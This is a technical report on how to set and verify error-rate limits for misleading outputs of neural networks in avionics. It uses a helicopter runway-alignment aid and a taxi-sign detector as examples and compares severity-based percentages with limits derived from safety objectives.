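# Error-rate requirements for misleading outputs of machine-learned avionics: global limits, local limits and statistical slack

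## Misleading outputs and aviation's safety targets

Machine-learned avionics are aircraft electronics that perform some function using a model fitted to example data, usually a neural network, instead of rules written by a programmer. Most of the model's outputs are close to the correct value, but a few are far off, and the two look alike on a cockpit display. An error-rate requirement sets a numerical limit on how often these large errors may occur. To use one, an engineer has to define which errors count and how many are tolerable, then show from a finite test that the model stays below the limit.

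Engineers have no settled method for setting error-rate requirements for misleading outputs. The fullest worked proposal is a master's thesis, Dalla Corte's *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), developed at the Politecnico di Torino with the helicopter division of Leonardo, the Italian manufacturer. It covers regression models, which output a number rather than a category, and is not an accepted standard. The main alternative comes from Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center. His *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the permitted error rate of an object detector from the aircraft's existing safety targets, whereas Dalla Corte sets percentages directly, by severity.

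### The example: a runway alignment aid

Dalla Corte applies his proposal to a hypothetical product, the Runway Alignment System, which helps pilots of large helicopters land by eye in daylight. A separate AI-based system detects the runway and switches the aid on. Once the final descent begins, a neural network predicts how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. At the design speeds of 120 to 160 knots, a helicopter covers roughly 620 to 820 metres in that time. The network's input is the last 12 seconds of flight data, sampled at 5 Hz. Each of the 60 samples contains ten numbers: latitude, longitude, ground speed, vertical speed, height above the ground, distance to the runway, and the sine and cosine of both the track and the heading.

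Ordinary software then adds the predicted change to the present position, compares the new point with the runway centreline and draws a correction arrow on a cockpit display. The system cannot operate the controls. The pilots cross-check the guidance against the flight management system and make minor corrections. The guidance stops at 50 feet. Dalla Corte describes the design only to give the safety analysis a context.

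### Wrong answers and missing answers

A regression model can fail in two broad ways: loss of function, where it produces no output, and misleading output, where the system delivers as valid a value that is unacceptably far from the truth. Dalla Corte counts a frozen output, where the model keeps returning one value without updating, as a kind of misleading output that sometimes deserves its own analysis because it has different triggers and is detected differently.

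A wrong arrow could be worse than no arrow. If the arrow disappears, the pilots fly the visual approach they would have flown anyway, with a little more work. If it stays and points the wrong way, they may follow it, near the ground and with little time to notice. Consistent with this, Dalla Corte classes total loss of the guidance as a minor failure, even when nothing on the display indicates the loss to the crew, and misleading guidance as a major one. The hazard table also covers the software that checks whether the input data are within limits. Errors there have the same two outcomes, since blocking good data leaves the crew without guidance and letting unsuitable data through leaves them with guidance that may be wrong.

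A misleading output is not always a more serious failure than a lost one. Pai gives the example of an emergency braking system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew. His hazard assessment, taken from earlier work, rates both a lost alert and a malfunctioning alert as minor, because the pilots are also watching for the signs and the alert is an extra layer of protection. The severity depends on how much the crew relies on the output.

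The braking example also blurs the boundary between a misleading output and a loss of function a little. When the detector misses a sign, the model wrongly outputs "no sign here", but the crew experiences this as a missing alert. A misleading output of the model can therefore become a loss of function one level up. The distinction is clearer for a network that outputs a position, because a wrong position is hard to confuse with a missing one.

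### Severity classes, safety objectives and assurance levels

Aviation graded such outcomes long before machine learning. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list how each aircraft function could fail and work out the effects in the flight phase or condition where the failure would do most harm. These effects determine the failure's severity class. Each class has a safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition, usually per flight hour. The table gives the classes as Dalla Corte adapts them from the industry guideline ARP4761A, with the objectives for large rotorcraft from the European certification specification CS-29.

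| Severity | Effect on aircraft and crew | Effect on occupants | Safety objective, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more workload | Discomfort | Below 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, significantly more workload | Physical distress or non-fatal injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | C |
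| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew unable to complete all required tasks | A small number of deaths or severe injuries | Below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, or a crew unable to do what is required | Multiple deaths | Below 10⁻⁹ | A |

From minor upwards, each step in severity divides the permitted probability by a hundred. A probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour means one occurrence in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 helicopters that each fly 500 hours a year would fly that many hours in two years.

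The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL), which sets the minimum rigour with which a company must develop and check a function or component. At level A, for instance, the people who verify the software must be independent of the people who developed it. Severity determines both the safety objective and the DAL, but the two address different problems. The safety objective covers random failures, such as a sensor or circuit board wearing out. Engineers can estimate how often these failures occur and combine the estimates in a fault tree to calculate the probability of the whole failure condition.

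Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a given version shows up whenever the triggering conditions recur. As Pai explains, the prevailing guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct errors. The probabilities in the table have therefore applied only to hardware. In the Runway Alignment System, the hardware that runs the network must produce misleading guidance less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and the software must meet level C. Neither requirement covers a bad forecast that the network makes when the hardware works and the code is correct.

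Process rigour doesn't cover that case very well. The software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements. The network in the Runway Alignment System has two recurrent layers of 64 cells, a further layer of 64 neurons and two output neurons, which gives about 43,000 adjustable weights when counted from the layer sizes. A reviewer can't trace any one of those weights to a requirement. The model also approximates a relationship that nobody could write down exactly, so some error is built in, and a bad forecast isn't a bug that developers can find and remove. Pai expects that learned components will have to meet a numerical safety objective as well as an assurance level, and his method treats the component, its hardware and its supporting software as one entity that has both.

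### A failure probability for a model that never changes

A probability of failure sounds odd for a model that doesn't behave randomly. Pai and Dalla Corte both consider models that stop learning before they enter service. Such a model is deterministic. It always returns the same output for the same input, so if that output is wrong once, it will be wrong every time.

Pai finds the randomness in the inputs. The model errs on some of the inputs it could receive, and operation supplies those inputs with certain frequencies. The failure probability p is the total frequency of the inputs on which the model errs:

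p = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's response to x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. For a model that outputs a number, "incorrect" has to mean "wrong by more than a stated threshold", since no forecast matches the truth exactly.

Suppose the alignment network errs on half of all inputs with a ground speed above 150 knots and on no others. At a heliport where 2% of inputs are that fast, p is 1%. At another heliport, where pilots come in faster and 10% of inputs exceed 150 knots, p is 5% with the same weights. So p depends on both the model and how it is used, and a figure for p has little meaning without the conditions of use.

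The formula needs a small change for forecasting, where Pai's assumption that each input has one correct response does not hold. Two helicopters with identical flight data over the past 12 seconds can be in different places 10 seconds later if a gust hits one of them. Dalla Corte lists wind as a source of uncertainty because it is not among the network's ten inputs. For such a model, the 1 or 0 in the formula becomes the probability of being wrong given x. The sum still works, and p is still the chance that an input drawn from operation gets a misleading output.

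One could object that all this applies to ordinary software too, since any deterministic program with a bug errs on some set of inputs, and those inputs occur with some frequency. I think the objection is mathematically correct.

Developers of ordinary software can fix each bug they find and aim to leave none, while developers of a learned model expect some errors to remain and cannot list them. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, acknowledges in its guidance that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation. The units also differ, since p is a probability per input and a safety objective is a probability per flight hour.

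### The operational design domain and the three data sets

Because p depends on the conditions of use, a developer has to state the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). For the Runway Alignment System, Dalla Corte specifies a height of 50 to 3,000 feet, a distance to the runway of at most 10,000 metres, a ground speed of 120 to 160 knots and a descent rate of 200 to 2,000 feet per minute. The helicopter's track must lie within 15 degrees of the runway's direction and its heading within 20 degrees. The system as a whole also requires daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, no wind shear and a marked concrete runway. Ordinary software turns the guidance off when an input value falls outside the numerical limits.

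EASA's definition of the ODD includes the distribution of the operating parameters as well as their range, and the heliport example shows why. Dalla Corte's table for the Runway Alignment System gives ranges but no frequencies, so it is enough to build the input check but not to determine p.

Developers cannot observe p directly, because that would require every input the model will ever receive. They estimate it from data, which they divide into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and adjust settings such as the number of layers. They use the test set, which must be independent of the training data, to measure the performance of the model they choose. If the test set resembles real operation, the share of misleading outputs in it is an estimate of p.

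Keeping test data separate from training data matters because a model can do well on familiar data by memorising it. If a team tries twenty models on the test set and keeps the best one, the winning score is also partly luck. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, excludes the test set from the whole cycle of training and validation. It allows several models to be tested on that set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees about unseen data may no longer hold.

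### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance on learned models is a Concept Paper that helps companies prepare while binding rules are still being developed. Issue 2, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024), covers "Level 1" systems, which assist a human, and "Level 2" systems, which can take decisions automatically under human oversight. The Runway Alignment System is a Level 1 system.

Those rules are some way off. EASA issued its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the separate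 domains of aviation. EASA's conference paper lists no second proposal among the agency's recent work, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency on 10 September 2026 as moving toward domain-specific requirements.

EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it to comment for ten weeks. The proposal widens the paper's scope to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3, where automation has more authority. It is still only proposed, which is a reason to work from the text of Issue 2.

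EUROCAE and SAE, which publish the existing guidelines for aircraft development, have been preparing a joint industry standard on machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Pai noted in 2025 that industry guidelines of this kind were still being drafted. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 does not mention the standard, and whether it has been published remains unconfirmed.

In Issue 2, objective SA-01 connects a model's errors to the safety of the aircraft. Under this objective, EASA expects the applicant (the company seeking approval) to carry out a safety assessment for every AI-based system and to address whatever is specific to machine learning. The objective has nine "anticipated means of compliance", which indicate in advance what EASA would accept as evidence.

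For now, EASA will not accept a learned component that contains items at assurance level A or B. A conventional component can be assigned a lower level when, for example, an independent backup protects against its failure, but EASA does not allow this reduction for learned components. In practice, this leaves failures of minor and major severity, so Dalla Corte concentrates on those.

SA-01 also covers the error rate itself. The applicant has to list the ways the component can fail and choose performance metrics that can be used to estimate the probability of each failure that matters to safety. An average error in metres is not enough on its own, because it can be low even when a few outputs are dangerously wrong. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, the probability estimates have to be conservative.

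A model may perform worse on unseen data than in testing, so a good test result is not yet a conservative estimate. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on known data and its expected error on new data. Evaluating this gap is a separate objective, LM-04, which is part of the assurance of the learning process. EASA names two ways to derive an upper limit on the gap, one from the model's complexity and one from its results on evaluation data. The limit then becomes a margin on the performance requirement under SA-01. If the permitted error rate is 5% and the margin is 1 percentage point, the model has to achieve 4% in the test. If the margin is too large to be workable, the applicant can constrain the learning process further to get a tighter limit, or change the design of the system around the model.

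EASA cautions that these errors are averages and that the applicant should take this into account. A model can meet its average and still perform badly in one region of the ODD, and the worked approach under SA-01 includes a step for finding the regions where large errors are concentrated.

SA-01 gives no figure for the tolerable share of misleading outputs or for how confident the applicant must be that the true share is below that limit. Dalla Corte's percentages are an attempt to supply both figures.

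## Deciding which errors count

A limit on misleading outputs has to specify which errors matter. The usual scores for regression models don't make this distinction, because most average over all errors.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose two networks each make 100 forecasts for the Runway Alignment System. Network A is wrong by 60 metres every time. Network B is wrong by 10 metres on 99 forecasts and by 800 metres on the last. The mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) is 60 metres for A and about 18 metres for B. By this measure B looks three times better, but only B ever gives the pilots a wildly wrong arrow.

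Squaring the errors before averaging gives large ones more weight. The root mean squared error, the square root of that average, is 60 metres for A and about 81 metres for B, so the ranking reverses. But a third network that was wrong by 81 metres on every forecast would get the same score as B, so the measure can't distinguish a steady moderate error from a rare huge one. Dalla Corte reports that some statisticians advise against squared-error measures and prefer the mean absolute error. That may be good advice for comparing forecasts in general, but following it for safety means using the measure that is least affected by B's bad forecast.

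The maximum error does reveal it, at 800 metres. But the maximum doesn't show how often such errors occur, because one in a hundred forecasts and one in a million produce the same value. It also tends to grow as the test gets longer, which would penalise a developer for testing more.

### The exceedance rate

Dalla Corte's alternative is to count. He takes the idea from aircraft monitoring, where analysts look for values beyond preset thresholds, and calls the result the exceedance rate (ExR):

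ExR(τ) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1(|Eᵢ| > τ)

Here D is the data set and |D| is the number of outputs in it. Eᵢ is the error of output i, and τ is the threshold. The term 1(|Eᵢ| > τ) equals 1 if the size of the error exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. ExR is therefore the share of outputs whose error is larger in size than the threshold.

A network makes eight forecasts with errors of 40, 370, 15, 410, 90, 120, 700 and 25 metres. If τ is 370 metres, only the errors of 410 and 700 metres are exceedances, because an error equal to τ does not count. ExR is then 2/8, or 25%. If τ is 100 metres, the errors of 370 and 120 metres also count, and the same network has an ExR of 50%. An exceedance rate means very little without its threshold, and a developer who picks τ after looking at the test errors can get almost any rate.

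ExR does not restrict training, so developers can still fit the network by minimising any average they choose. It also lets an aircraft manufacturer write a requirement for a supplier before either of them has installed the network in an aircraft.

All exceedances count equally, so an error of 410 metres and one of 7 kilometres each add one to the total. This is acceptable if all errors above τ affect the flight about equally and all errors below it are harmless. Dalla Corte therefore assumes that τ is well calibrated, so that exceeding it really is a failure. ExR includes harmless errors and overstates the danger if τ is too low, and omits errors that can mislead pilots if τ is too high.

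### Choosing the error function

"Error" also needs a definition. Dalla Corte's rule ERR-01 requires a function that compares the network's output ŷ with the true value y and captures the risk. When the output is a single number and overestimates are as bad as underestimates, he suggests the absolute difference, e = |y − ŷ|.

For many aircraft quantities, an error in one direction is more dangerous than an equal error in the other, but an absolute difference does not distinguish between them. For example, an estimate of height above the ground that is 50 feet too high is more dangerous than one that is 50 feet too low, because the crew believe they have more room than they do.

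The alignment network forecasts latitude and longitude separately. If a forecast is 300 metres off in each, both errors are under 370 metres, but the predicted point is 424 metres from the true one. This counts as an exceedance if the developer measures the distance between the points, but not if the developer checks each output separately.

Neither choice quite matches the risk, because the arrow on the display depends on where the predicted point lies relative to the runway centreline. Placing the point too far ahead along the runway's direction hardly changes the arrow, but a sideways error of the same size can reverse it. The sideways error is therefore the natural one to count under ERR-01.

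Dalla Corte's other rule, ERR-02, covers transformed errors. Developers often train on the square or logarithm of the error, and he permits such transformations for training and diagnostics. For ExR itself, developers must use either the original error e with threshold τ or the transformed error g(e) with threshold g(τ). If they use the transformed error, they must show that the two are equivalent.

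The equivalence holds because a strictly increasing function preserves order, so g(e) is larger than g(τ) exactly when e is larger than τ. Squaring turns the error of 410 metres into 168,100 and the threshold of 370 metres into 136,900, so the error is still an exceedance. Every 1 and 0 in the formula stays the same, and so does the total. If a developer squares the errors but not the threshold, every error above about 19 metres counts, and ExR in the list of eight rises from 25% to 87.5%.

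ERR-02 refers to "monotonic" transformations, which is a little too broad. The transformation has to be strictly increasing, at least around τ. For example, a function that caps every error at 300 metres never decreases, so it is monotonic in the usual mathematical sense. But it turns errors of 410 and 700 metres and the threshold of 370 metres all into 300, so no capped error exceeds the capped threshold and ExR drops to zero.

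### The operational tolerance

The threshold τ should be based on how much error the aircraft function can tolerate. Dalla Corte calls the largest acceptable error the operational tolerance, L, and requires τ ≤ L. If τ were larger than L, errors between L and τ would not be counted in the test, even though they would be unacceptable in flight. Setting τ below L gives some margin but raises the exceedance rate, so a developer has good reason to set τ equal to L, and most of the argument is then about the value of L.

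Dalla Corte prescribes an order of sources for the error tolerance. If a regulation or minimum performance standard applies, the developer must use it. If none applies, the developer uses the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system as the reference. Only if that is also missing may the developer rely on engineering judgement, and the aviation authority has to agree to the result.

He offers two methods for that last case. One works backwards from the system:

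L ≤ Δmax / k

Δmax is the largest deviation that the whole system can accept, and k is the sensitivity, the factor by which the system amplifies an error in the network's output. In a different landing aid, a network might estimate the angle between the helicopter and the centreline from a camera image, and software might convert that angle into a sideways distance. At 2,000 metres from the runway, one degree of error becomes 35 metres. If the system can accept 20 metres, L is 20/35, or about 0.57 degrees. At 5,000 metres, one degree becomes 87 metres and L falls to 0.23 degrees. Dalla Corte asks for the maximum sensitivity, so the limit is 0.23 degrees if the aid is used up to 5,000 metres away. For more complicated software, he suggests getting k from the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each final quantity changes with each output of the network.

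In the Runway Alignment System, a 100-metre error in the forecast is a 100-metre error in the predicted point, so k is 1 apart from the units. The hard part is deciding on Δmax.

The alternative starts from noise:

σ ≤ L ≤ kσ

Here σ is the irreducible error, which even the best possible model has because the data are noisy, and k is now a chosen multiple. σ must be a standard deviation for the units to match, although Dalla Corte describes it as a variance, which for a distance would be in square metres.

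This method is much weaker. If the noise follows a normal distribution, even a perfect model's error exceeds σ in about 32% of outputs, so a developer who set L at its lower limit could not meet the 5% that Dalla Corte permits for a major failure. L would have to be about 2σ for a perfect model to pass. More fundamentally, the accuracy the aircraft needs does not depend on how hard the wind is to predict. Since the developer also chooses k, they can use the formula to justify nearly any tolerance. The formula works better as a check on feasibility, because no network will meet a tolerance from the system margin that is smaller than 2σ.

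### The tolerance for the runway alignment aid

For his own example, Dalla Corte uses a regulatory value, the required navigation performance (RNP) for the approach phase, which is 0.3 nautical miles (NM), or about 556 metres.

The network can be wrong in latitude and longitude at once. If both errors are the same size, the combined error is the diagonal of a square, √2 times as long as a side. He therefore divides 0.3 NM by √2, gets 0.21 and rounds down to 0.2 NM for each output. He then converts this limit to degrees, the unit the network uses. One degree of latitude is about 60 NM, so 0.2 NM is 0.0033°. Degrees of longitude get shorter towards the poles. At 45° N, his representative latitude, one degree is 60 × cos 45°, or about 42 NM, so 0.2 NM is 0.0047°. He applies the stricter value, 0.0033°, to both outputs.

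His last line then reads ε ≤ 0.0033°. The ε must be a slip for τ, because elsewhere in the thesis ε is the margin subtracted from a permitted error rate, not an angle.

The stricter value is safe everywhere, since a degree of longitude is never longer than a degree of latitude, but it makes the limit in metres vary with latitude and direction. At 45° N, 0.0033° is about 367 metres from north to south and 259 metres from east to west. At 60° N, the east–west figure is 183 metres. The limit for the same network would therefore be tighter in Norway than in Italy, and tighter across a north–south runway than across an east–west one. Converting the errors to metres before comparing them with τ would avoid this.

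Even the looser figure, 0.2 NM, is hard to reconcile with lining up on a runway. It is about 370 metres, more than eight times the width of a 45-metre-wide runway. On an east–west runway, a forecast 300 metres off in latitude would count as acceptable. At 120 knots the helicopter covers 617 metres in the 10 seconds of the forecast, so a 300-metre sideways error corresponds to a course error of about 26 degrees.

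The simplest useful forecast without machine learning assumes that the helicopter keeps its present speed and direction. The table shows how far this forecast is from the true position after 10 seconds, for some manoeuvres that are rather brisk for a stable approach. The turn is at 3 degrees per second, the standard rate in instrument flying.

| Manoeuvre during the 10 seconds | Error of the straight-line forecast |
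|---|---|
| Steady turn at 120 knots | 160 m |
| Steady turn at 160 knots | 214 m |
| Slowing evenly from 160 to 120 knots | 103 m |
| Turning and slowing together, from 160 knots | about 220 m |

All of these errors are below 259 metres, so none would be an exceedance at 45° N in any direction. The calculation is rough because it assumes accurate readings of speed and direction at the start and leaves out violent gusts. Still, it suggests that a few lines of ordinary code could achieve an exceedance rate close to zero. A network could pass the same test without learning anything about how helicopters approach runways.

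The threshold would catch some gross faults. If the network froze and kept predicting no movement, each forecast would be wrong by at least 617 metres. But a limit that catches only a frozen network does little to protect a pilot who is following the arrow. Developers can easily check for this problem by running the straight-line forecast over the test flights. If its error almost never exceeds τ, τ is too loose to test the network.

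### What 0.3 nautical miles means

The figure is loose because it comes from RNP specifications, which apply to aircraft that follow a defined path using their own navigation equipment and have a function that alerts the crew when performance is inadequate. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in a 2016 advisory circular that an RNP value designates the 95% lateral navigation performance. An aircraft on a 0.3 NM segment must stay within 0.3 NM of the path 95% of the time, and it can be further away for the other 5% without violating this accuracy requirement.

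So 0.3 NM describes ordinary performance, not a boundary of failure. For rare large errors, the circular separately requires that the crew get an alert on the final segment if the probability of being more than 0.6 NM off the path is greater than 10⁻⁵. Dalla Corte uses the accuracy figure as his failure threshold and, coincidentally, permits 5% of outputs to exceed it before he subtracts the statistical margin. His requirement for misleading outputs is in effect an accuracy requirement, similar to the 95% in the standard he started from.

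The 0.3 NM also covers more than one kind of error. It limits the total system error, the distance between where the aircraft is and where it should be. The FAA lists three components: how far the pilot or autopilot steers from the indicated path, how far the stored path is from the intended one, and how far the estimated position is from the true one. Airbus, in training slides on these approaches, combines them as a root sum of squares. The FAA gives 0.25 NM as the normal limit for the displayed deviation on the final segment, so that is a realistic upper figure for the steering error. It would leave 0.17 NM for the other two components combined. Dalla Corte gives the entire 0.3 NM to the forecast, which isn't one of the three components.

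His division by √2 is easier to defend, though not for the reason he gives. The ATM Master Plan, the European plan for modernising air traffic management, applies the ±0.3 NM limit to the lateral and longitudinal errors separately. On that reading, the combined error doesn't have to be under 0.3 NM. But "lateral" means across the flight path, while the network's outputs are measured north and east. If the runway points north-west, equal errors to the north and east combine into a purely lateral error √2 times as large. Limiting the error in each output to 0.2 NM keeps the lateral error within 0.28 NM whatever the runway's direction.

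Regulators also use more than one number. The *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2013) from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, describes approach specifications with accuracies from 0.3 down to 0.1 NM or lower. A helicopter specification is named "RNP 0.3", but according to the FAA's table it excludes the final approach segment. The 0.3 NM figure for that segment comes from RNP APCH, a specification for instrument approaches.

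The navigation standard covers a different task from the one the Runway Alignment System performs. On an instrument approach, the navigation system has to bring the aircraft to a point where the pilots can see the runway and land by eye. The Runway Alignment System helps with the visual landing that follows, which the standard leaves to the pilots' eyesight. There is a good case that no regulation applies to this function. If none does, under Dalla Corte's own rules the developer would turn to an equivalent conventional system.

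### Alert limits in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a useful comparison because its engineers already distinguish accuracy from misleading information. *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, puts accuracy requirements in civil aviation at the 95% level. Requirements for integrity, the trust a user can place in the information, range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%.

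A receiver in flight cannot measure its own error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system declares itself unavailable. Navipedia defines "misleading information" as an error that exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit while the system is declared available. If the error also exceeds the alert limit, the information is "hazardously misleading". L corresponds most closely to the alert limit, and what this report calls a misleading output is closer to hazardously misleading information.

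*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check satellite signals against each other, gives the requirements for LPV-200, a satellite approach with vertical guidance. The alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically, far less than 370 metres. The probability that the error exceeds either limit without an alert within 6 seconds must be below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. A separate accuracy requirement is that 95% of vertical errors must be under 4 metres, about a ninth of the vertical alert limit.

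An alert changes which errors count as misleading. Suppose a network makes 1,000 forecasts with 20 exceedances, and a monitor withholds 50 forecasts, including 15 of the bad ones. ExR over all the forecasts is 2%. Of the 950 forecasts that reach the display, 5 are misleading, or about 0.5%. The 50 withheld forecasts are brief losses of function, which are less serious for this aid. A developer who wants credit for the monitor has to state which of the two rates the requirement limits, and count the withheld outputs separately.

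Definitions also differ on whether brief errors count. Navipedia leaves an excessive error out of the integrity statistics if it ends within the time allowed for an alert. ExR counts every bad output, even if the arrow jumps for a fifth of a second and returns before anyone can react.

The 40-metre limit would be a far more demanding threshold for the alignment aid. At 120 knots, a straight-line forecast would exceed it in any steady turn faster than about 0.75 degrees per second, so the network would have to predict the pilots' corrections to pass. The threshold may also be unattainable, because the alert limit applies to the aircraft's present position, while a forecast's accuracy also depends on what happens in the next 10 seconds. A 10-knot gust that began after the forecast and carried the helicopter sideways for the full 10 seconds would move it about 51 metres, and no network could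 have predicted that. Over 5 seconds, the same gust would move it 26 metres. If a sensible threshold cannot be met, shortening the forecast may be a better remedy than raising τ.

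## Setting the permitted error rate

After choosing the threshold τ, a developer has to decide how many outputs may exceed it. Dalla Corte's percentages by severity are much quicker to use than Pai's derivation from a safety objective, but only the derivation connects the number to what happens in flight.

### Percentages by severity

Dalla Corte's global requirement limits the exceedance rate (ExR) over the whole test set. The table below lists his limits alongside the safety objectives for large rotorcraft.

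| Severity of a misleading output | Highest permitted ExR | Safety objective, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit | None |
| Minor | 10% − ε | Below 10⁻³ |
| Major | 5% − ε | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | Below 10⁻⁹ |

The worst misleading failure that the network can cause determines which row applies. For the Runway Alignment System this is a major failure, so the limit is 5% − ε. The margin ε allows for the finite size of the test. In the bottom row, a margin of 1 percentage point would reduce the limit to zero, so only a network with no exceedances would pass.

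Dalla Corte gives two reasons for his figures. He considers them ambitious for today's networks but achievable in a well-run development, so a company could credibly show that it meets them. He also says that they apply to the network alone and are not safety objectives in their own right. Designers combine them with monitoring, fallback functions, human oversight and operating restrictions. He adds that the hazardous and catastrophic rows may need further investigation.

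Neither reason explains why the limit should be 5% rather than 2% or 8%. The figures are based on engineering judgement rather than calculation. The error rate a network can achieve also depends heavily on τ. With τ at 370 metres, even the straight-line forecast would probably have an error rate close to 0%, while at 40 metres it might be impossible for any network to achieve 5%.

The spacing of the rows is also odd. From minor to catastrophic, the safety objective becomes a million times stricter, but the permitted percentage becomes only ten times stricter. Designers would normally put more safeguards around a more dangerous function, so the two columns don't have to tighten at the same rate. But those safeguards then have to provide the remaining factor of 100,000, and Dalla Corte does not allocate it to any of them.

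### Working back from a safety objective

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes treating a learned classifier's error probability much like the failure probability of a hardware part. Engineers would use it in the hazard analysis to calculate a hazard probability, which they would compare with the highest tolerable rate. For safety, they would use an upper bound on the error rather than the error measured in a test. It is a vision paper with no worked example.

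Safety engineering and machine learning both rely on probability but often define and interpret the key concepts differently, which makes the calculation harder. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists this difference among the main challenges for certified systems that use machine learning.

Pai works through the example of an emergency braking system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. He adapts the system and most of its safety figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A missing alert is a minor failure, so the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours. The fault tree allocates a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on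 average, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai calls this the objective per taxi operation.

The network examines 12 successive images for the sign and reports a hit or a miss for each. Ordinary software confirms the sign if there are at least 6 hits, in any order, so the system misses the sign if there are 7 or more misses.

The figure of 12 images comes from the time available for detection. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and needs another 20 metres to brake at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time is roughly ten a second.

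Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here i is the number of misses, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. For p = 0.1, there are 792 ways to have exactly 7 misses, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, so their combined probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Exactly 8 misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining terms add very little. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of what the objective permits.

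Pai then finds that the total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which is therefore the largest tolerable miss probability. He sets the test requirement at 0.1, and the difference of 2.4 percentage points serves the same purpose as Dalla Corte's ε. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Both methods give about 10% for a minor failure, but this is a coincidence. Pai's figure depends almost entirely on how the software combines the images. The table below applies his formula to other confirmation rules with the same 12 images and objective.

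| Hits needed to confirm the sign | Largest tolerable miss probability per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

The failure is equally severe in every row, so severity alone cannot determine the permitted error rate. A developer also has to know what the rest of the system does with the outputs.

A rule that needs only one hit looks best in the table, but it would raise an alarm whenever the network detected a sign that wasn't there. A full derivation would also limit these false alarms. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and he acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

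The permitted error rate also depends on the choice of formula. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution for the same system, with 5 hits needed, and permitted a miss probability of 0.19. Pai criticises this choice as weakly justified. A miss probability of 0.19 would lead to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs under the binomial formula, twice the objective.

One of Pai's requirements is inconsistent with the rest. He limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows two misses (0.167) but not three (0.25). But a network with p = 0.1 has three or more misses in about 11% of sets, even if the images are independent. If a developer applied the limit to each set, a network that met the sign-level objective would often exceed it. The limit could still be useful as a warning level.

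### An objective per approach

The American company Xwing derived a limit in a similar way for a network that finds the runway in camera images. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, classified an undetected runway as a major failure and permitted a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They then used a search algorithm to test the detector in simulation at different distances and glide angles, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. They had stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant could do about a bad result.

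One proposed remedy is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way lets the developer meet the original limit without changing the network. The aircraft has to manage without the detector further out, so the remedy replaces misleading outputs there with a planned loss of function.

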